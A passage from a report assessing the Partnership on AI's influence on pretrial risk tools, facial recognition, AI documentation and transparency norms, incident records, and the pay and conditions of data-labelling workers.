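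Ochigame also pointed out that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, because the market was small and the technology too controversial. In its report, the Partnership asked courts, legislators and specialist vendors to change their practices, but asked almost nothing of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The report's severity is therefore weak evidence that the Partnership would be equally severe with its own members.

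### What happened to the bill and the tools

Senate Bill 10 never took effect. The bail bond industry funded a campaign for a referendum on the law, which had qualified for the ballot by January 2019, before the Partnership's report came out. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). HuffPost reported that Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California had also opposed it, partly because of racial bias in the tools. Some voters probably shared that concern and others wanted to keep cash bail, so the result is weak evidence about the Partnership's influence.

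Courts kept using the tools after the bill's defeat. The state had already set aside $75 million for pilot projects meant in part to "validate and expand" their use, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates*. Less than two weeks after the vote, the Daily Journal's *Judicial Council group* (2020) quoted Justice Marsha Slough, who chaired the courts' working group on the subject, as saying the pilot would continue "regardless of SB 10".

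California voters rejected a law requiring risk tools, but the Judicial Council of California told legislators in April 2026 that all 58 of the state's trial courts now use them. Thirty-seven counties use the Public Safety Assessment or are switching to it. Local programmes produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025, and the state provides $70 million a year for pretrial services.

California introduced safeguards that resemble some of the Partnership's requirements. Senate Bill 36, which became law in October 2019, requires local agencies to check a tool's validity at least every three years and publish information about it, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. The enacted text, in the California Legislature's *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (2019), also requires an annual public report on outcomes and potential bias. These duties cover part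 of the eighth and tenth requirements. However, the California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2019) shows that senators introduced the bill on 3 December 2018, nearly five months before the Partnership's report. Partnership staff were already drafting their statement by then, so they may have had some influence on the bill, but Senate Bill 10 had also called for rules on validation and bias.

Later results from California also give some reason to doubt the Partnership's pessimism. The state's courts reported that the pilot programmes released more defendants before trial and reduced rearrests. The courts cannot attribute these results to the risk scores alone, because most of the pilot projects also sent people reminders of their court dates. But the results suggest that a programme can do some good with tools that fall short of the ten requirements.

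Courts' risk-scoring tools have become hard to remove. In 2025 the Judicial Council of California opposed AB 1018, a bill to regulate automated decisions, and estimated that compliance would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. LAist reported that opponents warned courts could lose their pretrial tools. Legislators put the bill on hold that September.

### PATTERN

The Partnership objected more firmly to PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether federal prisoners will be arrested again after release. The Justice Department developed it under the First Step Act of 2018. On 26 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Attorney General William Barr told prisons to prioritize inmates with a "minimum" PATTERN score, the lowest risk level, for home confinement. Two days later, the Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020) reported that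 only 7% of Black men in federal prisons would qualify. The Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse* gives a figure of 30% for white men and attributes both numbers to an earlier version of the tool.

On 30 April the Partnership published its objections in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* (Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova, 2020), which argued that the tool treated the risk of any new arrest, often for a minor offence, as a danger to the public. Nobody had tested it on people moved to home confinement early, let alone during a pandemic. It also did not account for illness, so a young diabetic with several minor convictions could rank behind a healthy older prisoner. The Partnership noted that prisons had moved only 1,576 people since Barr's memo, just over 1% of those at risk. It accepted that PATTERN might still be useful for its original purpose of guiding rehabilitation programmes.

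The paper added technical detail to a campaign others had begun. In its *Letter to Attorney General Barr*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had already objected to PATTERN's record on race and to its use in an emergency. The Partnership later described the paper and its arguments but reported no change in policy.

The Justice Department revised PATTERN and attributes the changes to people outside the department. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* credits public comments for the removal, before the pandemic, of two items thought to worsen racial disparities. Outside experts found further discrepancies in January 2021. A large racial gap remained. WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) quoted an ACLU lawyer who said the department had found 7% of Black people in its sample at minimum risk, compared with 21% of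 white people. The tool is still part of the federal system, and GAO, Congress's auditor, described version 1.3 in January 2026.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition was a harder subject for the Partnership because members were selling it. Between September 2019 and January 2020, the Partnership held workshops with companies, civil society organisations and other groups, and published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* in February 2020. The paper carries the same disclaimer as the court report but sets no requirements for using the technology. The Partnership declared specific policy recommendations "out of the scope".

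It explained clearly how facial recognition works. A system turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares this with stored lists and gives each pair a similarity score. Verification checks one face against one identity, as when someone enters a secure building. Identification searches a whole database for possible matches, and its use by the police worries people most. In both cases a person chooses the score above which the system reports a match. A lower threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones. Even the maximum score does not prove that two pictures show the same person.

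The Partnership on AI also produced a list of questions for officials to ask about facial recognition systems, and an interactive version, *Bringing Facial Recognition Systems To Light*. These could help a city council question a vendor, but they contained no recommendations for members to adopt or ignore.

The contrast with the court report fits Ochigame's prediction that the Partnership would be bolder where its corporate members had nothing to lose. A less cynical explanation is that experts agreed almost unanimously about detaining people on current risk scores, while partners disagreed deeply about facial recognition, a dispute that contributed to Access Now's resignation. The two explanations overlap, since disagreement about banning a product comes partly from the companies that sell it.

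The companies changed course four months later, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology. On 10 June Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, saying it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

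Campaigners had been asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police since at least 2018. The *AP Primer to Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), by the policy consultancy Access Partnership, concluded that the protests and growing evidence of bias had made the political and public harm greater than the returns. This is an outsider's reading of the companies' motives, but the timing supports it, because three rivals acted within four days, after years of criticism. The Partnership on AI's workshops may have informed some of the employees involved, but its paper had not asked any company to stop.

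The restrictions also had limits. Data Center Dynamics' *IBM stops selling general purpose facial recognition tools* questioned at the time what "general purpose" meant and whether IBM would still sell custom systems. In 2023 IBM signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that included facial recognition for police and immigration officers, and said this was consistent with its 2020 promise. In 2021 Amazon extended its suspension until further notice, and in 2024 Microsoft added a ban on facial recognition by US police to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service. Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions are narrower than a general ban on surveillance, and either company can lift its own without asking the Partnership.

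### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's promises on military work followed a similar course. After employees protested against its Pentagon contract in 2018, Google published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. These principles were more specific than the sixth tenet, which mentions neither. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights but don't rule out any particular use.

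Google could make this change and still say it upheld the tenet, because the wording leaves each member to judge which weapons or surveillance systems violate human rights.

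## Openness: model documentation, publication norms and incident records

Members of the Partnership on AI commit to open research under its third tenet, and they profess a belief in accountable research and understandable systems under other tenets. From 2019 onwards the Partnership advised developers on how to document their systems, how to publish risky research and what to disclose when releasing a large model. It also launched a public database of AI failures during this period. Most of the evidence that anyone used the advice comes from governments and small pilot projects. By 2025 the large AI developers in the Partnership, except IBM, were about as secretive as developers outside it.

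### ABOUT ML

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so reading its code reveals little about what it will do. In 2018 researchers proposed two kinds of document to help. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, how, and for what purpose. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, limitations and test results.

Hanna Wallach, Margaret Mitchell, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Timnit Gebru, who had worked on these proposals, then held a series of meetings. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story* traces the ABOUT ML project (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles) to those meetings. AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019) described a plan to start with draft recommendations and to make developers think about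 everyone a system affects, including the general public. The Partnership on AI later stated the goal as "an industry-wide norm for the documentation of machine learning systems".

ABOUT ML recommends that developers document a system from design to deployment, covering its data, algorithms, performance and maintenance. For example, a bank with a model for scoring loan applications would record where the training data came from, how accurate the scores were, and who must retest the model when the bank's customers change.

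Most of ABOUT ML was in the earlier proposals. The Partnership on AI said in its 2021 reference document that it wanted to "amalgamate key contributions across separate partner initiatives". Its main addition was attention to who writes each document, when, and who keeps it up to date. This is useful because an out-of-date model card can mislead people more than having none. But a company that publishes model cards today may have taken the idea directly from the original researchers, some of whom worked at Google and Microsoft, so the spread of model cards is weak evidence of ABOUT ML's influence.

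The Partnership tested its advice in three organisations. Tanjaya (2024), in *Documentation for Better Transparency*, compared the results.

- UN OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, already had a review process for models that predict crises. Aid teams volunteered their models, and reviewers assessed the technical quality and the ethics. The pilot team found that the aid teams could explain how their models worked but often did not see the ethical implications, and that the reviewers needed to involve them earlier.
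- Biologit, a start-up that makes software for monitoring the side effects of medicines, wanted to become a leader in transparency in its field. One employee said staff wrote most documents ad hoc, "often long after a release".
- Intuit, a large financial software company, wanted to automate its documentation. Its staff had trouble tracking down information from the teams that owned each model or dataset.

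In surveys during the pilots, staff at all three organisations often said that maintaining and updating documents was a problem. They rated the time required as high and the direct financial cost as low. This suggests that a company mostly needs to give its engineers time for the work, which may be the hardest thing to get when a rival is about to release a product.

The pilots show that the advice was usable and helped teams find weaknesses in their procedures. They did not measure whether outsiders understood the systems better afterwards. None of the three organisations was a leading developer of general-purpose AI or a founder of the Partnership.

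A US commission on AI and national security recommended ABOUT ML to Congress in 2020 as a model for federal agencies, and the White House cited it in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Partnership on AI's timeline lists these citations and the pilots, but no founding company that adopted ABOUT ML.

### Publishing research that others could misuse

Publishing a discovery can help other people do harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce disinformation and spam. Some researchers praised its caution and others called the decision a publicity stunt. The field had no agreed way to decide what to publish, and the Partnership spent the next two years consulting researchers about the problem.

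The Partnership published six recommendations in 2021. It asked individual researchers to disclose more about their work and routinely discuss its possible harms. It asked research leaders to review those harms earlier in a project and praise staff who pointed them out, and it asked conferences and journals to consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for the riskiest papers. The recommendations did not say how dangerous a result had to be before a researcher should withhold it, so two laboratories could follow them and reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

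The clearest case of adoption was Meta's release of OPT-175B in May 2022. This language model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta's researchers wrote in the accompanying paper that they were following the Partnership's recommendations for individual researchers, along with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. They published their code and a logbook of the daily problems they met in training, and let researchers apply for a copy of the model.

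Meta took specific steps and credited the Partnership for them, but it might have taken them anyway. It had published a great deal of AI research before 2021, and it stood to gain from being more open than OpenAI. Meta did not keep up the practice. It released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

### What to disclose about a foundation model

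A foundation model is a large model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In October 2023 the Partnership published guidance on releasing such models safely. The guidance divides them into three bands of increasing capability: specialised models with a narrow purpose, advanced narrow and general-purpose models, and "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models. The strictest advice applies to the top band.

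The guidance also depends on how the developer releases the model:

- open access, where anyone can download the model and run it;
- restricted access, where customers use the model over the internet on the developer's terms;
- closed deployment, where the developer uses the model only within its own products or for selected clients;
- research release, where the developer shares the model to demonstrate a result and not as a commercial product.

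The Partnership on AI advised developers of frontier models to begin with restricted access and widen it in stages, because nobody can take back a model once others have downloaded it. In a later summary, the Partnership listed the main documents it asks for in this guidance.

| Stage | What the developer should document |
|---|---|
| Research and development | A "pre-system card" with plans for testing and managing risk, the intended approach to training data, and a written argument that the model will be safe |
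| Release | A "key ingredient list" covering computing power, number of parameters, architecture, approach to training data, test results and known risks; instructions for companies that build on the model; findings from experts who tried to make it misbehave |
| After release | Incidents, usage and breaches of the rules for users |
| Throughout | Environmental impact, severe risks to jobs, and effects on human rights |

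This guidance is far more specific than the tenets, and an outsider can check much of it. The Partnership compared the guidance with eight frameworks from governments and international bodies and found that most gave little detail about the form and content of the documents they called for.

In 2025 the Partnership followed up on part of the advice with *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study of 13 model providers by Tanjaya and Jacob Pratt. The study drew on more than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry. The Partnership groups the results under four practices: sharing data on how people use a model, supporting research into its effects on society, reporting incidents and rule-breaking, and sharing feedback from users. Tanjaya and Pratt collected over 70 examples of organisations following at least some of these practices.

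Examples show that a practice is possible, but not how common it is. A single blog post about usage counts as an example, and so do figures published every month. The Partnership's summary gives no adoption rates and concentrates on obstacles, including a lack of common standards, difficulty in sharing data, and "misaligned incentives". To address the incentives, the Partnership recommended that policymakers explore where rules are needed, suggesting that the voluntary guidance it relies on might not be enough.

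### Measuring openness

The best measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced outside the Partnership since 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what goes into a flagship model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (such as its abilities and risks), and what happens after release. Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements, and the companies can challenge the results.

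| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 and the 17-point fall in 2025 partly reflect changes in how the Index was compiled, so the fall doesn't mean that companies disclosed 17% less. In 2023 the researchers used information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports for the Index, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025 the researchers made the test harder, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that only nine indicators stayed the same. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly.

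Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Fewer companies explained the stages of training than in earlier editions. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and a stricter test probably doesn't fully explain that drop, since Amazon lost only two points and Google six.

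The member list that the Partnership on AI (2026) published in its annual report makes it possible to separate partners from other companies.

| Company | Partner in 2025? | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | No | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | No | 66 |
| Anthropic | No | 46 |
| Google | Yes | 41 |
| Amazon | Yes | 39 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 35 |
| DeepSeek | No | 32 |
| Meta | Yes | 31 |
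| Alibaba | No | 26 |
| Mistral | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | No | 14 |
| xAI | No | 14 |

The five partners average 48.2 and the eight other companies average 36.0, but IBM accounts for nearly all of the gap. The other four partners average 36.5. IBM also has commercial reasons to be open, because it sells AI to businesses whose lawyers want to know what is in it, and it uses that openness to advertise its models. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came second and third without belonging to the Partnership. IBM's model is also fairly small. The company put the cost of building one version at $10 million, so it probably has fewer valuable secrets to protect than a company at the frontier.

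Changes in scores over time don't point to an effect of membership either. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon, a founding member, rose from 12 to 39, while Meta, another founder, fell from 54, the highest score in 2023, to 31. AI21 Labs, a non-member, rose from 25 to 66.

Partners do look better on one measure, their willingness to take part. The share of companies that agreed to write a report for the Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The Index names 22 of the 23 companies approached in 2025. Five of the eight partners among them wrote a report, compared with two of the 14 other companies. The three partners that declined were Adobe, Apple and Microsoft. Membership may make a company more used to answering outsiders' questions, but it is at least as likely that big American companies have both the staff to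 write reports and the reputations that lead them to join the Partnership. Among all the companies that declined, one said this sort of transparency did not suit businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to other businesses.

The Index is also a rough test of whether companies published the "key ingredient list". Two years after the Partnership asked for it, Amazon, Google and OpenAI scored zero on the indicators for basic information about the model, which include its size and architecture. The indicator for basic properties requires a company to disclose all of them, so one that disclosed only some would still score zero. Of the five partners, only IBM revealed how much computing power it had used in the final training run. The guidance is voluntary, so these companies broke no promise, but most of the Partnership's best-known members did not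 publish the specific facts it had requested about the most important models.

The Index awards points for disclosure regardless of what is disclosed, so a high score does not prove that a company behaves well. A company could earn points by fully describing poor working conditions or a weak safety test. Critics would then at least have information they could use, which is roughly what the fourth tenet means by accountability.

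### The turn to secrecy

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training data sources and computing power. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out all of this, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much. He said competition was the more important reason at the time, and that safety would matter more as models grew more powerful.

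Google DeepMind made a similar change. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Some of the researchers said it had become harder to publish results that helped competitors or made Google's Gemini models look bad. The company said its researchers could still publish and contribute to the field. Both OpenAI and DeepMind were members of the Partnership at the time.

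The competitive reason is plausible because training a leading model is very expensive, and a rival that learns which methods worked can avoid paying for the ones that failed. Wan and colleagues add two legal reasons for withholding information. Authors and publishers have sued developers for using their work as training data, and a detailed list of sources would help them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing a model's risks may also make it easier for people harmed by the model to sue the company.

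The safety argument for withholding information is strong in some cases. Instructions for getting round a model's safeguards could help criminals directly, and so could the model itself if it were capable enough. The argument is much weaker for other things companies withhold. Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water used to build their models. It is hard to see how a terrorist could use energy figures, but a competitor could use them to estimate the scale of a training run.

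Companies can also disclose safety measures without revealing much sensitive information. Eight of the 13 described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason not to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues say the Index, a public ranking produced by academics, prompted some of these disclosures, at least among companies that chose to cooperate.

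Even developers that let anyone download their models withhold a good deal of information about them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also found that the four most capable models in September 2026 were all closed.

### The AI Incident Database

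Aviation authorities have long kept records of accidents and near misses so that airlines can learn from one another's mistakes. AI had no comparable record until the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020, with more than 1,000 reports. A report is usually a news article, and several reports can describe the same incident. In Incident 72, police reportedly arrested a man after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". A company about to release a translation service could search for such cases and test for the same error.

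A representative of XPRIZE, a member organisation that runs technology competitions, managed the AI Incident Database at first. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate organisation set up by the database's founders, now runs it. In January 2026 the database's operators said it needed steady funding as well as grants for particular projects, and announced a one-year trial of partnerships with firms that help companies comply with AI rules.

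Atherton (2026), writing for the project, reported that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. It had added 109 in the previous three months. These figures can't show whether AI is causing more harm, because many of the new entries describe old events and the total also depends on how thoroughly editors search. The summer batch included a cluster from Kosovo, and in the spring Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for cases that the database had missed.

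Anyone can submit a report to the database, and its editors also look for reports themselves. It relies on public media reports and so probably misses many incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. It is likely to miss failures that a company fixes before journalists hear of them, and these may be the most useful ones for other developers to learn from.

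There is little sign that developers routinely report their own failures to the AI Incident Database, although the Partnership's 2023 guidance asks them to report incidents after release. According to the database, its founder, Sean McGregor, has written that the effort to collect safety data is probably at an "impasse" unless companies bring their legal and engineering departments closer together. The two departments have good reasons to disagree, because engineers at every company would benefit from reading about one another's mistakes, but a lawyer sees a public report as an admission that could be used in court. A company that reports alone takes that risk, while its competitors learn from its mistakes without sharing the risk.

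## Pay and conditions for the workers who label AI data

In 2022 DeepMind changed how it hires and pays the people who label its data, after working with the Partnership on AI. This is the best-documented case of a member changing its internal procedures on the Partnership's advice. There is much less evidence that the workers earned more as a result, or that other developers made the same changes.

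### The work and the 2021 white paper

Many AI systems learn from data that people have prepared by hand. They outline pedestrians in street photographs, correct speech transcripts or mark comments as hateful. The Partnership calls this work data enrichment, a term that covers preparing, cleaning and labelling data, checking what a model produces, and moderating content.

AI developers can assign data labeling to their own staff or contractors, pay a company that recruits and supervises the workers (a managed service), or post small tasks on a crowdsourcing platform, where independent contractors usually earn a fee for each task. On many platforms, the client can reject finished work, and the worker may then lose both the fee and the good rating needed to get more tasks.

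The Partnership on AI interviewed clients and suppliers in 2020 and held five workshops with more than 30 people from AI companies, suppliers, and civil society and labour organisations. This work led to its white paper *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*, published in June 2021. The paper describes inconsistent pay, unclear instructions, long and irregular hours, and stress from graphic material. The Partnership addressed its advice to clients because their everyday decisions affect all of these. For example, a client who writes vague instructions may reject work done in good faith. The Partnership advised clients to test each project on a small scale, pay for training time, and ask suppliers about base wages and support for workers who see disturbing content.

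### How DeepMind adopted the advice

DeepMind already had an ethics committee for experiments on human participants. Its rules assumed that people could leave a study freely and that their pay did not depend on finishing a task. DeepMind was starting more projects that used data workers, but these did not fit the committee's rules because data workers are paid for completed tasks.

According to *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022), staff from the Partnership and DeepMind's responsible development team first examined how the company's researchers were setting up these projects. They drafted new guidance and showed it to researchers, engineers, lawyers and security experts. Two research teams then tried it on real projects. The joint team surveyed and interviewed them before their labelling work began and again when it was under way or finished.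 After further changes, DeepMind put the documents on an internal website and announced the new rules to the whole company.

The central document is two pages long and contains five guidelines:

1. Choose a suitable payment method and pay every worker above the local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before the full project.
3. Identify the right workers for the task.
4. Give workers tested instructions or training materials.
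5. Set up clear and regular ways to communicate with workers.

A living wage is what a person needs for a basic but decent life in a particular place, and it is often higher than the legal minimum. The first guideline is harder to apply when workers earn a fee per task, because the fee has to reflect how long the task takes. The Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers…*, a public version of the guidance, warns against using the median time from the pilot. If the living wage is $6 an hour and the median worker needs four minutes per task, a fee based on the median would be 40 cents, and a slower worker who needs six minutes would earn only $4 an hour. A fee based on six minutes would be 60 cents, which gives the slower worker the full $6.

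DeepMind also banned mass rejections of work without a reason and promised to pay workers for their time unless there was clear evidence of fraud. It uses suppliers only in regions where workers receive cash rather than gift cards.

Researchers planning a project fill in an application, and staff from five departments, including legal and security, check it against the guidelines. A team with a strong justification can ask for an exception, but DeepMind allows none to the living wage or to the rule that workers must have a way to contact researchers about problems. This makes the policy far more demanding than the Partnership's tenets.

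The joint team originally planned only the guidelines and the review process, but added a checklist for writing instructions because researchers kept asking what counted as "clear". The first version required every item, but some items did not suit every project. Examples of common mistakes help someone labelling road signs, but make little sense if the researcher wants a person's instinctive reaction. The final version separates items that every project needs from those that only some need. DeepMind also created a table comparing suppliers and a spreadsheet of living wages by country and city. Researchers must treat those wages as minimums.

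The spreadsheet only partly solved the problem of pay. Some platforms show only a worker's country, so researchers may use the national average. If the living wage averages $4 an hour across a country but is $6 in its capital, DeepMind could pay a worker in the capital $4 without breaking the rules. Some platforms also make it hard to pay different rates within one project or to contact the same workers again.

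Some researchers worried that the new rules would cost money and slow them down. DeepMind's leaders and its responsible development team decided that the rules would save time, because researchers would no longer have to work out good practice themselves. They also expected better data, which would lower costs in the long run. Jindal gives no figures for time, cost or data quality before and after the change, so the leaders' case rested on a plausible prediction. They may well have been right, but a company that expected the rules to cost more than they saved would have had less reason to adopt them.

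### What the case study measured

The surveys and interviews covered DeepMind's researchers, whose early feedback was generally positive. They found the review efficient and said it made them think about how a project's design would affect workers.

Jindal does not report what any worker earned before or after the change, how many workers the rules covered, or how many projects reviewers altered or refused. She acknowledges that the effect on workers was difficult to assess immediately, and that the Partnership "is not positioned to audit" AI developers. When the Partnership announced the case study in *PAI and DeepMind Collaborate to Develop Tools for Sourcing Enriched Data Responsibly*, it said it planned to take workers' feedback into account in later versions.

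Less than four months after the case study, DeepMind made a more confident claim in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (2023), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The company wrote that the changes had "enhanced the experience of the people involved", but it offered no evidence from those people.

The case study is also not an independent evaluation. Jindal led the project for the Partnership, DeepMind staff helped design the changes, and the company agreed to let the Partnership publish the lessons. All of them had reasons to want the project to look successful. But their account of the new procedures is detailed and includes problems they had not solved, which makes it fairly convincing evidence that DeepMind adopted the procedures.

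The Partnership deserves some of the credit for DeepMind's rules, but probably not all of it. DeepMind's responsible development team was already working on guidelines for these projects, so the company would probably have written some rules anyway. It turned to the white paper because it could find no existing standard. The Partnership's main contribution was probably to make the rules better for workers, since a company writing alone might have concentrated on data quality.

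### Whether other developers followed

The Partnership's page on the guidelines names only DeepMind as having adopted them. Other companies may use them without saying so. But Jindal called DeepMind "the first company we collaborated with", and the Partnership does not appear to have published a similar study of another company.

DeepMind was an unusually easy case because it already reviewed research on human participants and could add data workers to that process. A more commercial company might have to create a review process from scratch. It is also unclear how widely the rules now apply within Google, because the case study and the OECD entry both predate DeepMind's April 2023 merger with Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories.

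In June 2023 the Partnership on AI formed a group of employees from AI companies to discuss what was preventing companies from adopting the guidelines. Its *Protecting AI's Essential Workers*, published in August 2024, set out a five-step path based partly on those discussions. The first step was still to adopt the guidelines. The Partnership also released draft questions for companies to ask their suppliers and a template for public reports on data work, but it did not name any new adopters.

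### OpenAI and Sama

Shortly after the white paper came out, OpenAI hired Sama, a fellow member of the Partnership, to do the kind of work the paper described. OpenAI had been a member since January 2017, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Apple, OpenAI Join 'Partnership On AI' Consortium*, and gained a board seat at that time, according to AFP's *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017). Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, joined in September 2019 under its earlier name, Samasource (Mila, 2019). An employee of each company took part in the white paper's workshops, and Sama promoted the paper on its website.

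In November 2021, five months after the Partnership published the paper, OpenAI began sending Sama passages of text describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled them so that OpenAI could build a toxic-content filter that later became part of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of company documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers. Sama disputed several findings.

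| | Time's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers | Individual and group sessions available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover benefits, supervisors and other costs. A client looking only at its own bill could easily have believed it was paying well.

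According to Time, the most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Time did not compare the labellers' pay with a local living wage, so its figures do not directly show whether Sama met the standard DeepMind later adopted. The Partnership published its five guidelines only after this work had ended, but OpenAI could have used the white paper's advice to ask about base wages and support for people who see graphic material.

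OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that one-to-one counselling was available. The Partnership wrote the white paper largely to persuade clients not to leave these matters entirely to suppliers. DeepMind's policy makes its own researchers responsible for ensuring workers receive a living wage.

Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories as part of a separate project, which OpenAI said was a miscommunication. The four workers said managers had told them the reason was an article Time had published that month about Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations may be true, and the timing suggests that bad publicity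 had at least some influence, but neither involves the Partnership.

The cancellation did not clearly help the workers. Some lost their jobs, and most of the others moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content. For a junior labeller on a basic salary of $170 a month, that meant losing more than a quarter of salary and bonus combined. One worker recalled telling managers that the job was "a way to provide for our families".

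Neither OpenAI nor Sama lost its membership in the Partnership on AI after Time's investigation, and both were still partners in 2025. In October 2023, nine months after the investigation, the Partnership on AI (2023) announced that Brittany Smith, a policy head at OpenAI, was joining its board.

### Conditions in 2025 and 2026

More recent research describes similar problems across the industry. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study with a union of African data workers and a non-governmental organisation, found that workers objected to exploitative conditions, not to the work itself. This fits the reaction of the Sama employees, who lost income when their employer withdrew. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report on Africa and Asia from the German development agency GIZ, found that workers had extremely limited access to health support for trauma and that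 confidentiality agreements routinely prevented them from reporting harm.

These problems also occur in richer countries. The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) describes poor conditions in the United States, based on a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews. The union campaigns on this issue, and its respondents may not be typical. TechEquity, one of its research partners, belongs to the Partnership on AI, so the Partnership has members on both sides of this dispute.

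Independent ratings provide another check. Fairwork, a research project that scores online work platforms on pay and other conditions, published new ratings in 2025 (cited in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, 2026). Such ratings can help a client choose a supplier, but they do not show what the client paid or demanded.

This research suggests that one developer's policy has not changed the industry, even if DeepMind follows it faithfully. None of the research tested DeepMind's own projects, so it does not show that the company broke its rules.

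### What companies still do not disclose

Outsiders often cannot find out which developer is responsible for a worker's conditions. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch research group, which identified at least 30 companies and platforms supplying data work. Large technology companies usually do not name the suppliers they use. Stanford CRFM has also asked developers about data workers' wages and locations since it published the first Transparency Index in 2023.

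The Partnership on AI returned to the subject in 2025. *Workers Participating in Transparency* concludes that efforts to make AI transparent "largely omit impacts on workers", including people whose jobs AI may change or eliminate as well as data labellers. The accompanying summary, *Improving Labor Transparency in AI through Worker Inclusion*, names OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as an exception, because it discussed the model's possible effects on automation, job quality and inequality and described OpenAI's practices for data workers. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months after Time's investigation, so the publicity may have encouraged it to describe those practices.

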